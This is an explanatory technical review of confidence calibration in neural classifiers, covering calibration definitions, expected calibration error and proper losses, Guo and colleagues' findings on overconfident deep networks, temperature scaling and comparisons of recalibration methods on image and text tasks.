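# Calibration of neural network confidence in language and vision models

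## What calibration means and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which output a probability with each answer, such as "cat, 0.80". Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the answers are right. A network is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with probability 0.80, on 60% of those it gives with 0.60, and so on. It is overconfident if it is right less often than its probabilities imply, and underconfident if it is right more often.

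The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 in which Hallenbeck grouped 123 rain forecasts by their probability. It rained after eight (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because calibration is a property of many predictions taken together.

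Calibration matters when someone acts on a model's probabilities. Suppose a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed case. The policy that minimizes expected harm is then to raise the alarm only when the probability of a real case is above 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If the model's probabilities are miscalibrated, 0.8 is the wrong threshold to apply to them.

Findings about the calibration of neural networks seem at first to conflict. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the deep networks of their day were poorly calibrated, usually overconfident. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe a more mixed picture since then, in which models that pass once over a very large dataset are often well calibrated but tend to lose this calibration when developers train them further for a specific task. The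 findings may conflict partly because the models differ and partly because the measurements do, since both "confidence" and "calibration error" have more than one definition.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

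$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability, here 0.67.

The softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. It does not guarantee that they match any real frequency. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the answer as it was and raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. Two networks can therefore agree on every answer, and so have exactly the same accuracy, while one is far more confident than the other. (Temperature scaling, a common repair for miscalibration, changes only this overall scale.)

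Confidence also cannot be lower than $1/K$, because it is the largest of $K$ probabilities that sum to 1. A two-class model therefore never has a confidence below 0.5, while a model with 1,000 classes can go down to 0.001.

### The top answer and the whole vector

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

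where $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ the correct label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Given 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The condition concerns only the top answer and ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, calls it the most common form of calibration.

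A stronger condition covers the whole vector of probabilities. Writing $f(X)$ for the vector that the model outputs on input $X$, it requires

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = \mathbf{p}) = p_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every vector } \mathbf{p}$$

Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, use a self-driving car to explain the difference between calibration of the top answer and calibration of the full probability vector. One classifier gives 0.9 to "no creature", 0.1 to "person" and 0 to "animal". Another gives 0.9 to "no creature", 0 to "person" and 0.1 to "animal". A test of the top answer treats the two outputs as identical, though a driver would want to react differently to them. The paper also constructs a three-class model that always has a confidence of 0.6 but whose full vectors are wrong. When it outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3),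 the true frequencies are (0.7, 0.0, 0.3), and when it outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), they are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The errors in the first class cancel, so the model is still right 60% of the time.

Classwise calibration lies between the two conditions and checks each class separately against all the rest. Textbooks such as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) rank the three, nearly correctly, from weakest to strongest as confidence, classwise and whole-vector calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give a rare exception, a set of 40 predictions that is calibrated class by class but not in its top answers. Twenty of the predictions have a confidence of 0.4, but only 7 of those are right instead of 8.

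Researchers disagree about how much weaker the condition on the top answer is than the condition on the whole vector. Vaicenavicius and colleagues call it "much weaker", while Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call it "slightly weaker, but more practical". The whole-vector condition is hard to test with 1,000 classes because hardly any two inputs receive the same vector, so there are no groups in which to count frequencies. The top answer yields a single number per prediction, and a test set of ordinary size has enough predictions to cover the scale from 0 to 1.

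Even the top-answer condition applies only to an average over inputs. For example, a model might give every photograph a confidence of 0.8 but be right on 95% of daytime photographs and 65% of night-time ones. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the model meets the condition because it is right on 80% overall, although 0.8 is too low for the daytime photographs and too high for the night-time ones.

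### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Ranking, also called discrimination, is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can do well on either measure without being calibrated, and it can be calibrated while doing poorly on both.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the confidences, so squaring them all, which turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36, leaves AUC unchanged but makes a calibrated model miscalibrated. In *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015) report an example from simulated two-class data,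 in which a classifier had an AUC of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.99 but its probabilities were off by 0.14 on average. Their AUC measures how well the classifier ranks members of one class above members of the other, not right answers above wrong ones.

A model can also be calibrated but useless. Suppose 70% of the reviews in a dataset are positive, and a model answers "positive, 0.70" to every review without reading it. It is right 70% of the time, which matches its confidence, but it cannot tell one review from another. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that such a base-rate predictor satisfies even the strong condition on the whole vector, just as the ideal predictor does. Many other calibrated predictors lie between these two extremes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues show that a model is also calibrated if it looks at any one feature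 of the input and reports the true class frequencies given that feature.

Besides calibration, forecasters want sharpness, or refinement, which is roughly how far the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, state the goal as making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. The two aims conflict somewhat, because more informative predictions are harder to keep calibrated (*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, 2026).

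### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A network's confidence can take any value between its minimum and 1, so almost no two predictions have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort predictions into bins, for example all those with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, and compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, of each bin $B_m$. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, an overconfident one falls below it, and an underconfident one rises above it.

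Older diagrams for two-class problems are read differently because their horizontal axis shows the probability of one fixed class instead of the confidence in the answer. For example, a probability of 0.1 for "spam" is a confident prediction of "not spam". An overconfident model's predictions are too close to 0 or 1, so the points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

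$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any bin, $\max_m |\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)|$. It matters more when large errors in one region could do serious harm. Machine learning papers usually credit both ECE and MCE to Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, who used ten bins and the probability of a fixed class. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) traces ECE back to Foster and Vohra in 1997. Guo and colleagues applied ECE to the top answer, which is now the common form for neural networks.

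Take 1,000 predictions that fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.030 |

The last column sums to an ECE of 0.058, and the MCE is 0.06. The mean confidence over all 1,000 predictions is 0.845 and the accuracy is 0.787, so the model is overconfident by 0.058 on average, which equals the ECE.

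Now suppose accuracy on the first group is 0.65 instead of 0.55. The gap is still 0.05, but the model is now underconfident on these 200 predictions and still overconfident on the other 800. ECE and MCE use the absolute values of the gaps, so they stay at 0.058 and 0.06. Overall accuracy rises to 0.807, and average overconfidence falls to 0.038.

The absolute value of the average overconfidence never exceeds ECE, and the two are equal only when no two bins err in opposite directions. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a model is overconfident, underconfident or a mixture of the two. That requires the diagram or a measure that distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. Lane's review of 82 calibration measures lists only a few that do. One is the ratio of expected to observed cases, where a value above 1 indicates overconfidence. In this example, the ratio for correct answers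 is 845/787, or 1.07, before the change and 845/807, or 1.05, after it. In global measures like this one, overconfidence in one region can cancel underconfidence in another, so a badly calibrated model can score a perfect 1.

The choice of bins can also change the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. ECE computed from a finite test set is a biased estimate of the true value.

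### Cross-entropy, the Brier score and proper losses

Two other measures need no bins. Cross-entropy loss, or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label, averaged over the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

The Brier score, which goes back to a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared distance between the probability vector and a vector $\mathbf{y}_i$ with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere:

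$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

In this form it runs from 0 to 2. Some authors, Lane among them, also divide by the number of classes, which makes the score of a 1,000-class model a thousand times smaller. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if the model assigns probability zero to even one correct label.

Both are strictly proper losses, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss. Suppose an answer has a true probability of 0.8 of being right. A model that reports 0.8 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.50. Reporting 0.6 raises it to 0.59, and reporting 0.97 raises it to 0.73. Overstatement raises the loss more here because the rare wrong answers incur a very large loss.

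Proper losses measure calibration and sharpness together, and it is possible to separate the two. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) writes the squared error of a two-class prediction as

$$\text{squared error} = \text{variance of the outcome} - \text{sharpness} + \text{lack of calibration}$$

The first set of 1,000 predictions above illustrates this if we treat each confidence as a forecast of whether the answer is right. The variance of the outcome is 0.787 × 0.213, or 0.168. Subtracting sharpness (the variance of accuracy across the three groups, 0.019) and adding lack of calibration (the average squared gap, 0.003) gives a squared error of 0.152. A forecaster who gave every answer the same confidence of 0.787 would have a better ECE than these predictions, at zero, but a worse squared error, at 0.168.

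ECE is not a proper loss, so it should not be the only target. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* goes further, arguing that under previously known calibration measures, a miscalibrated predictor can have a lower expected error than one that outputs the true probabilities.

Nearly all neural classifiers train on cross-entropy, which is lowest at the true probabilities, but the trained networks can still be miscalibrated. Minderer and colleagues explain that calibration is guaranteed only at the minimum of the loss with unlimited data. Real networks have finite data, which they can overfit, and may be unable to represent the true probabilities. Berta and colleagues add that the calibration and sharpness parts of the loss reach their minimums at different points in training, so stopping when the total loss is lowest leaves some miscalibration.

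### Images, text and the stages of training

Most of the vision results come from image classification, in which the model picks one class for each picture. Guo and colleagues used datasets with 10 to 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images. The other three datasets cover house numbers, 200 species of birds, and 196 kinds of cars.

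The text tasks had far fewer classes and far less data than the image tasks. The model sorted news articles into 20 categories or 8 topics, or rated film reviews on a scale of two or five grades. The largest text training set had about 9,000 documents. Comparing images with text on such datasets therefore also means comparing many classes with few.

Developers first train large language models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary, often tens of thousands or more, and the softmax turns these logits into probabilities. This is classification with a very large number of classes, so the same definitions apply. Of all the tokens predicted with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be the ones that actually follow. Confidence in a whole written answer is harder to define, because the same answer can be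 worded in many ways.

Most current models are trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a large general dataset, such as hundreds of millions of labelled pictures or a huge amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on the task of interest, usually with much less data. A difference in calibration between two models can arise in either stage.

Distribution shift is a difference in kind between the training data and the test data; papers on text often call such test data "out-of-domain". Minderer and colleagues, for example, took models trained or fine-tuned on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on blurred and pixelated copies, and on cartoons and sculptures of the same objects. Every definition of calibration refers to frequencies in a particular set of data, so the same network can be calibrated on the photographs and overconfident on the cartoons.

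## 2005 to 2017: From calibrated small networks to overconfident deep ones

### Before deep networks

In 2005, neural networks were among the best-calibrated classifiers. *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, including ones from medicine, forest cover and particle physics. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana trained every model on 4,000 cases with at most 200 attributes each, and drew reliability diagrams from separate test data.

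The networks' diagrams followed the diagonal closely. Recalibrating the probabilities after training slightly improved the networks' calibration on one problem, forest cover, but slightly worsened it on average over all eight. Logistic regression was equally well calibrated. Boosted decision trees and support vector machines, both popular at the time, gave probabilities too close to 0.5. Naive Bayes, which wrongly treats attributes as independent within each class, gave probabilities too close to 0 and 1. All ten methods used the same training data, so these differences came from the methods.

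The diagrams probably make the networks look somewhat better calibrated than was typical. The authors trained networks of many sizes and plotted, for each problem, the one with the best calibration before or after correction. The diagrams therefore show that a small network could be well calibrated, but are weaker evidence about a typical one. The authors also reported squared error and cross-entropy rather than expected calibration error (ECE), so their figures can't be compared directly with later ECE results.

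Text models of that period also differed by method. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on 100,000 tweets, half of which had contained a smiley. The authors deleted the smileys, and the models had to predict from the remaining words which tweets had had one. The two models classified about equally well, but the calibration error was 0.105 for naive Bayes and 0.041 for logistic regression. (These are root-mean-square gaps between probability and frequency, which are never smaller than the average gaps in ECE.)

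The paper describes both models as underconfident at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones, but all its probabilities are for the class "happy". A low probability of "happy" means high confidence that the answer is not "happy", so both models were overconfident in their answers at both low and high probabilities.

For part-of-speech tagging, Nguyen and O'Connor compared a hidden Markov model, which models the joint probability of tags and words, with a conditional random field, which predicts the tags directly from the words. They trained the conditional random field on only 3,000 of the 11,772 training sentences so that both models were about 88.7% accurate. The conditional random field was better calibrated on 39 of the 47 tags.

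The best-calibrated model in the study predicted whether two noun phrases in a document refer to the same thing. Its error was below 1% over 4.3 million pairs. This was probably an easier test, though, because most pairs in a document are unrelated and a probability near 0 is right for them. The study used this model to put error bars on counts from *New York Times* articles. For example, the intervals overlapped too much to tell whether the newspaper had reported more attacks by NATO or by Yugoslavia in mid-1999.

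None of these text models was a deep network. Logistic regression, the conditional random field and the small networks of 2005 all learn to predict the label directly, and they were better calibrated than the models that relied on strong independence assumptions. These results gave no reason to expect that more accurate networks would be worse calibrated.

### LeNet and ResNet on the same images

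Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that they were. Their main example compares two networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. LeNet is a five-layer design from 1998. The other network is a ResNet with 110 layers, a design in which shortcut connections carry signals past groups of layers, which makes very deep networks trainable. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the ResNet's was far above it. The same paper has results for both designs on CIFAR-10:

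| Dataset | Network | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet 110 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.57% | 3.02% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 110 | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.74 |

The last column, the ratio of ECE to error, helps compare networks with different error rates. A network that gave every answer a confidence of 1 would have an ECE equal to its error, so a ratio near 1 means the network is almost as overconfident as it could be. On CIFAR-10 the two ECEs are not far apart, but the ResNet makes far fewer errors and is nearly certain about most of them.

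A third network, a Wide ResNet, had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%, according to *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021). This 15-point gap matches the ECE of 15.0% that Guo and colleagues reported for the network, so it was overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

Guo and colleagues' finding is only loosely comparable to the 2005 result they present it as reversing, because the earlier study used two classes instead of 100, tables of attributes instead of photographs, and networks picked for their calibration. The comparison of LeNet with ResNet is better evidence because it uses the same images, classes and measure for both. But the two designs differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which differences matter.

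### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

To narrow this down, Guo and colleagues varied one feature at a time:

- **Depth.** They added layers to a ResNet with 64 filters per layer. ECE grew substantially, while classification error tended to fall.
- **Width.** They fixed the depth at 14 layers and added filters to each layer, with the same result.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique standardizes the signals inside a network during training, which makes deep networks easier to train. Adding it to a six-layer network raised accuracy slightly and made calibration worse, whatever the other training settings.
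- **Weight decay.** This is a penalty on large weights. Developers had come to use much less of it, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 had a tenth of what earlier ones had. In a 110-layer ResNet, more weight decay meant lower ECE, and ECE went on falling well after accuracy had peaked.

The authors say they cannot claim causality. Even the smallest networks in the depth and width experiments were somewhat miscalibrated, and the larger ones were more so. The link between size and overconfidence also does not always hold, and later image models are exceptions.

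### How a network overfits the loss

The explanation that Guo and colleagues offer starts from the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a network multiplies all its logits $z_k$ by a common factor $s$. For an example whose correct class is $y$, the loss changes with $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{loss}}{ds} = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

The sum is an average of the logits, weighted by the network's current probabilities. If the network classifies the example correctly, $z_y$ is the highest logit and lies above any such average. The rate is then negative at every $s$, so larger logits always lower the loss. The loss reaches zero only when the logits are infinitely far apart.

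A deep network can learn to classify nearly all its training examples correctly. After that, training can keep lowering the loss just by increasing the weights, which enlarges the logits. But the network still misclassifies some new images, and on those, larger logits raise the loss because they take probability away from the correct class.

As a worked example, suppose that every image gets logits of 2, 1 and 0. On the training images the top class is always correct. On the test images it is correct 72% of the time, and otherwise the second class is. Enlarging the logits then has these effects:

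| Factor $s$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 72% |

The training loss falls throughout, even as the network goes from slightly underconfident to badly overconfident on the test images.

Guo and colleagues observed this pattern while training a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. On the 250th pass through the training data (epoch 250), they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to a tenth. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately. Test loss then rose for the rest of training, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. A developer who selects the version with the highest accuracy therefore gets an overconfident network.

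Rescaling the logits doesn't change the network's answers, so something else in the network must have improved during the same epochs to lower the error rate. Berta and colleagues, in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, measure this improvement by the refinement error, the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. The refinement error can keep falling while calibration gets worse, and the total loss rises if the calibration error grows by more than the refinement error falls.

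Other researchers have tested the explanation more directly. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked correct and incorrect test predictions separately. After they cut the learning rate at epoch 150, the average test loss and ECE both rose. The whole rise in loss came from misclassified images. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling, as it should if the logits are simply growing. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) reports that the overall size of the logits does grow during training.

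Mukhoti and colleagues also intervened on the supposed cause. They replaced cross-entropy with focal loss,

$$-(1 - p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct label and $\gamma$ is a number the developer sets. The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $p_y$ approaches 1, so examples that the network already classifies confidently have little further effect on the weights. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 17.52% to 4.5%, and its test error hardly moved (23.3% and 23.22%). The last-layer weights also ended up smaller than under cross-entropy. This is the best evidence here that growing confidence on already correct examples causes much of the miscalibration, at least for image networks of this kind. On a two-class sentiment task with a small text network, focal loss raised ECE from 7.37% to 9.19%, apparently because it pushed the network into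 underconfidence.

A model can be overconfident without memorizing its training set. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* shows that plain logistic regression is overconfident even with far more examples than parameters. Its simulation used 2,000 examples with 100 attributes each. In the setting it analyses, calibration error grows in proportion to the ratio of attributes to examples. This may be why logistic regression looked well calibrated in 2005. Most of the problems tested then had fewer than 130 attributes for 4,000 cases, so the expected error was small.

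Stopping training early to limit overconfidence reduces accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the epoch with the lowest ECE on held-out data, the network had a significantly higher test error. Berta and colleagues propose correcting the probabilities after every epoch, keeping the epoch with the lowest loss after correction, and applying the correction to the final network.

### The image and text results side by side

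Guo and colleagues reported these results, among others, for image and text networks:

| Dataset | Network | Classes | Training examples | Test error | ECE | ECE ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | ResNet 110 | 100 | 45,000 | 27.83% | 16.53% | 0.59 |
| ImageNet (images) | ResNet 152 | 1,000 | 1.3 million | 22.31% | 5.48% | 0.25 |
| House numbers (images) | ResNet 152 | 10 | 598,388 | 1.98% | 0.44% | 0.22 |
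| 20 News (text) | averaging network | 20 | 9,034 | 20.06% | 8.02% | 0.40 |
| Reuters (text) | averaging network | 8 | 4,388 | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.29 |
| SST binary (text) | TreeLSTM | 2 | 6,920 | 11.81% | 6.63% | 0.56 |

The averaging network averages a document's word vectors and passes the result through three layers. The TreeLSTM combines the words of a film review step by step, following the grammatical structure of each sentence.

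ECE is much higher on CIFAR-100 than on any text dataset, but ImageNet has a lower ECE than two of the three text datasets. The scores on Reuters and the house numbers are very low mostly because the networks made few mistakes there. In the last column, all three text networks fall within the range of the image networks.

The table doesn't show whether text itself affects calibration, because the text networks were also small and had few classes and little training data. The choice of network alone makes a large difference. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the same 20 News task and found an ECE of 17.92%, more than twice the averaging network's 8.02% and as high as that of their 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Their network also made more errors (26.68%), but that explains only part of the difference. Small text networks were overconfident too, and in 2017 there was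 no good evidence that text models were better calibrated than image models.

### Temperature scaling

If the main fault of an overconfident network is that its logits are too large, dividing them all by one number should go a long way towards repairing it. This is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibration method for neural networks. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

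where $T$ is the temperature, a positive number. Take logits of 4, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ nothing changes, and the confidence is 0.94. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.74. As $T$ grows without limit, the confidence approaches 1/3, its minimum with three classes, and as $T$ approaches 0 it approaches 1. The order of the classes never changes, so neither does accuracy.

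The developer fits $T$ after training, on held-out data, by choosing the value with the lowest cross-entropy loss. The network itself stays fixed. At the best temperature, the average logit of the correct class equals the average that the network's own probabilities imply:

$$\sum_i z_{i,y_i} = \sum_i \sum_k q_{ik}\, z_{ik}$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is the scaled probability of class $k$ for example $i$. At this point, the rate of change given earlier, summed over the held-out examples, is zero. The fit needs held-out data because the training set may have no such point: a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss with larger logits. Later theory extends the idea of a model whose loss no simple adjustment can lower.

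Temperature scaling reduced the overconfident ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues also found that the best temperature rose steadily during training, as one would expect if the logits became increasingly too large. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) fitted temperatures to eight networks on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The temperatures ranged from 1.07 to 2.14. All were above 1, which means that all eight networks had been overconfident.

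Scaling by a single temperature doesn't remove all miscalibration. It reduced ECE from 19.9% to 5.3% for the network with a temperature of 2.14. For the network with a temperature of 1.07, ECE fell only from 5.3% to 4.6%, so rescaling could not correct most of that network's miscalibration. A temperature above 1 also lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers.

$T$ is usually chosen by minimizing the loss, but Clarté and colleagues propose the value at which average confidence equals accuracy on the held-out data. In the worked example above, for a network that had reached a factor of 3, minimizing the loss would give a temperature of about 2.1 and leave confidence at 0.77, above the accuracy of 0.72. Matching confidence to accuracy would give a temperature of about 2.5 and a confidence of 0.72. On real networks the two temperatures were close (2.14 and 2.28 in the most extreme case),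 and so were the resulting calibration errors.

### Rival methods

Several older methods also correct probabilities after training. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, handles two-class models. It multiplies the model's score by one number, adds another, and uses an S-shaped curve to turn the result into a probability. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that works for any number of classes.

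Histogram binning dates to 2001, when Zadrozny and Elkan wanted probabilities good enough for decisions in which some errors are worse than others. Their paper was *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*. The method sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces every probability in a bin with the fraction of its cases that are positive. If 62% of the cases with predictions between 0.7 and 0.8 are positive, every future prediction in that range becomes 0.62. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it uses the data to place the steps and never lets the function decrease.

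More flexible calibration methods need more held-out data. When Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana varied the held-out set from 32 to 8,192 cases, Platt scaling beat the more flexible isotonic regression on small sets, but isotonic regression was as good or better from about 1,000 cases on.

With more than two classes, binning and isotonic regression calibrate each class separately against the rest, then rescale the results to sum to 1. This can change which class the model predicts. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own factor and adds a constant, while matrix scaling lets each new logit depend on all the old ones. With 100 classes, vector scaling has 200 parameters and matrix scaling has 10,100.

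Guo and colleagues fitted all of these and measured ECE, in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet 110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
| ImageNet, ResNet 152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | no result | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| Cars, ResNet 50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet 110 | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
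| House numbers, ResNet 152 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 20 News, averaging network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 | 5.52 |
| Reuters, averaging network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| SST binary, TreeLSTM | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.65 |

Matrix scaling overfits badly when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, its 10,100 parameters were fitted to only 5,000 held-out images, which left the ResNet worse calibrated than before and raised its test error from 27.83% to 38.77%. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling would need about a million parameters, the fit did not converge. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, so it was almost equivalent to temperature scaling. The authors conclude that the miscalibration of these networks is essentially one-dimensional, which is consistent with their explanation that the logits are too large.

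They also write that temperature scaling "outperforms all other methods on the vision tasks", but their results don't quite support this. Temperature scaling has the lowest ECE in ten of the 15 image rows of the full table. Histogram binning does better on the cars, the house numbers and the ResNet 110 on CIFAR-10, where isotonic regression and a Bayesian form of binning also do better. Vector scaling has a slightly lower ECE for two networks on CIFAR-100. In each of the four text rows, some other method has a lower ECE.

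Most of these margins are small. The largest on an image dataset is 0.61 percentage points, on the cars dataset. With 4,020 test images, the standard error of the network's accuracy alone is about 0.55 points, so the difference could easily be noise.

Binning gives a low ECE, but it can also make a network less accurate. It raised test error from 14.28% to 16.24% on the cars and from 22.31% to 48.1% for the ResNet on ImageNet. Cross-entropy loss counts lost sharpness as well as miscalibration, and temperature scaling has a lower loss than histogram binning, its Bayesian form and isotonic regression in all 19 rows, including those for text. Vector scaling has a lower loss than temperature scaling in seven of the 15 image rows. Guo and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for ECE, but it is still good practical advice. Temperature scaling is about as good as anything else they tried, doesn't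 change accuracy and takes a fraction of a second to fit.

Later comparisons also found binning weaker, but reported better results for methods with more parameters. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) tested corrections on 104 two-class tabular datasets and found that adding a constant to the scaling, as Platt did, noticeably improved on temperature scaling. With larger held-out sets, a version that also had a quadratic term did better still. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) ran dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 combinations of dataset and model. They scored each method by how much it improved a proper loss instead of by ECE, and found that smooth corrections did better than binning. Their benchmark covers tabular data and images but not text.

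## From 2019: Why calibration scores from images and text are hard to compare

Guo and colleagues compared image and text networks by their expected calibration error (ECE), computed with 15 bins. From 2019, several groups found that ECE can be too low or too high, by an amount that depends on the bins, the size of the test set and the model's accuracy. Image and text studies usually differ in all three, so part of a difference in ECE between them can come from the measurement.

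### Errors that cancel and gaps that arise by chance

ECE is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions fall into the same bin, because their errors cancel out. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 predictions. The model gives 450 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.52 and 550 right answers with a confidence of 0.58. With ten bins, every prediction lands between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean confidence in that bin is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so ECE is 0.003. Bins half as wide would separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.465.

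In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the calibration error but cannot raise it. They also recalibrated an image network that classified 64.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, then measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. These figures are root-mean-square gaps, but they found the same pattern with ECE. Temperature scaling outputs a continuous range of confidences, so no finite number of bins can rule out error hidden by binning. A low ECE after temperature scaling therefore means only that little error is visible at that bin width.

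Finer bins have a cost, because the accuracy in a small bin varies by chance. Suppose a bin is perfectly calibrated, with $n$ predictions and a true accuracy of $a$. The observed accuracy will usually miss $a$ by a little, and ECE counts misses in both directions as error. The expected gap is roughly

$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

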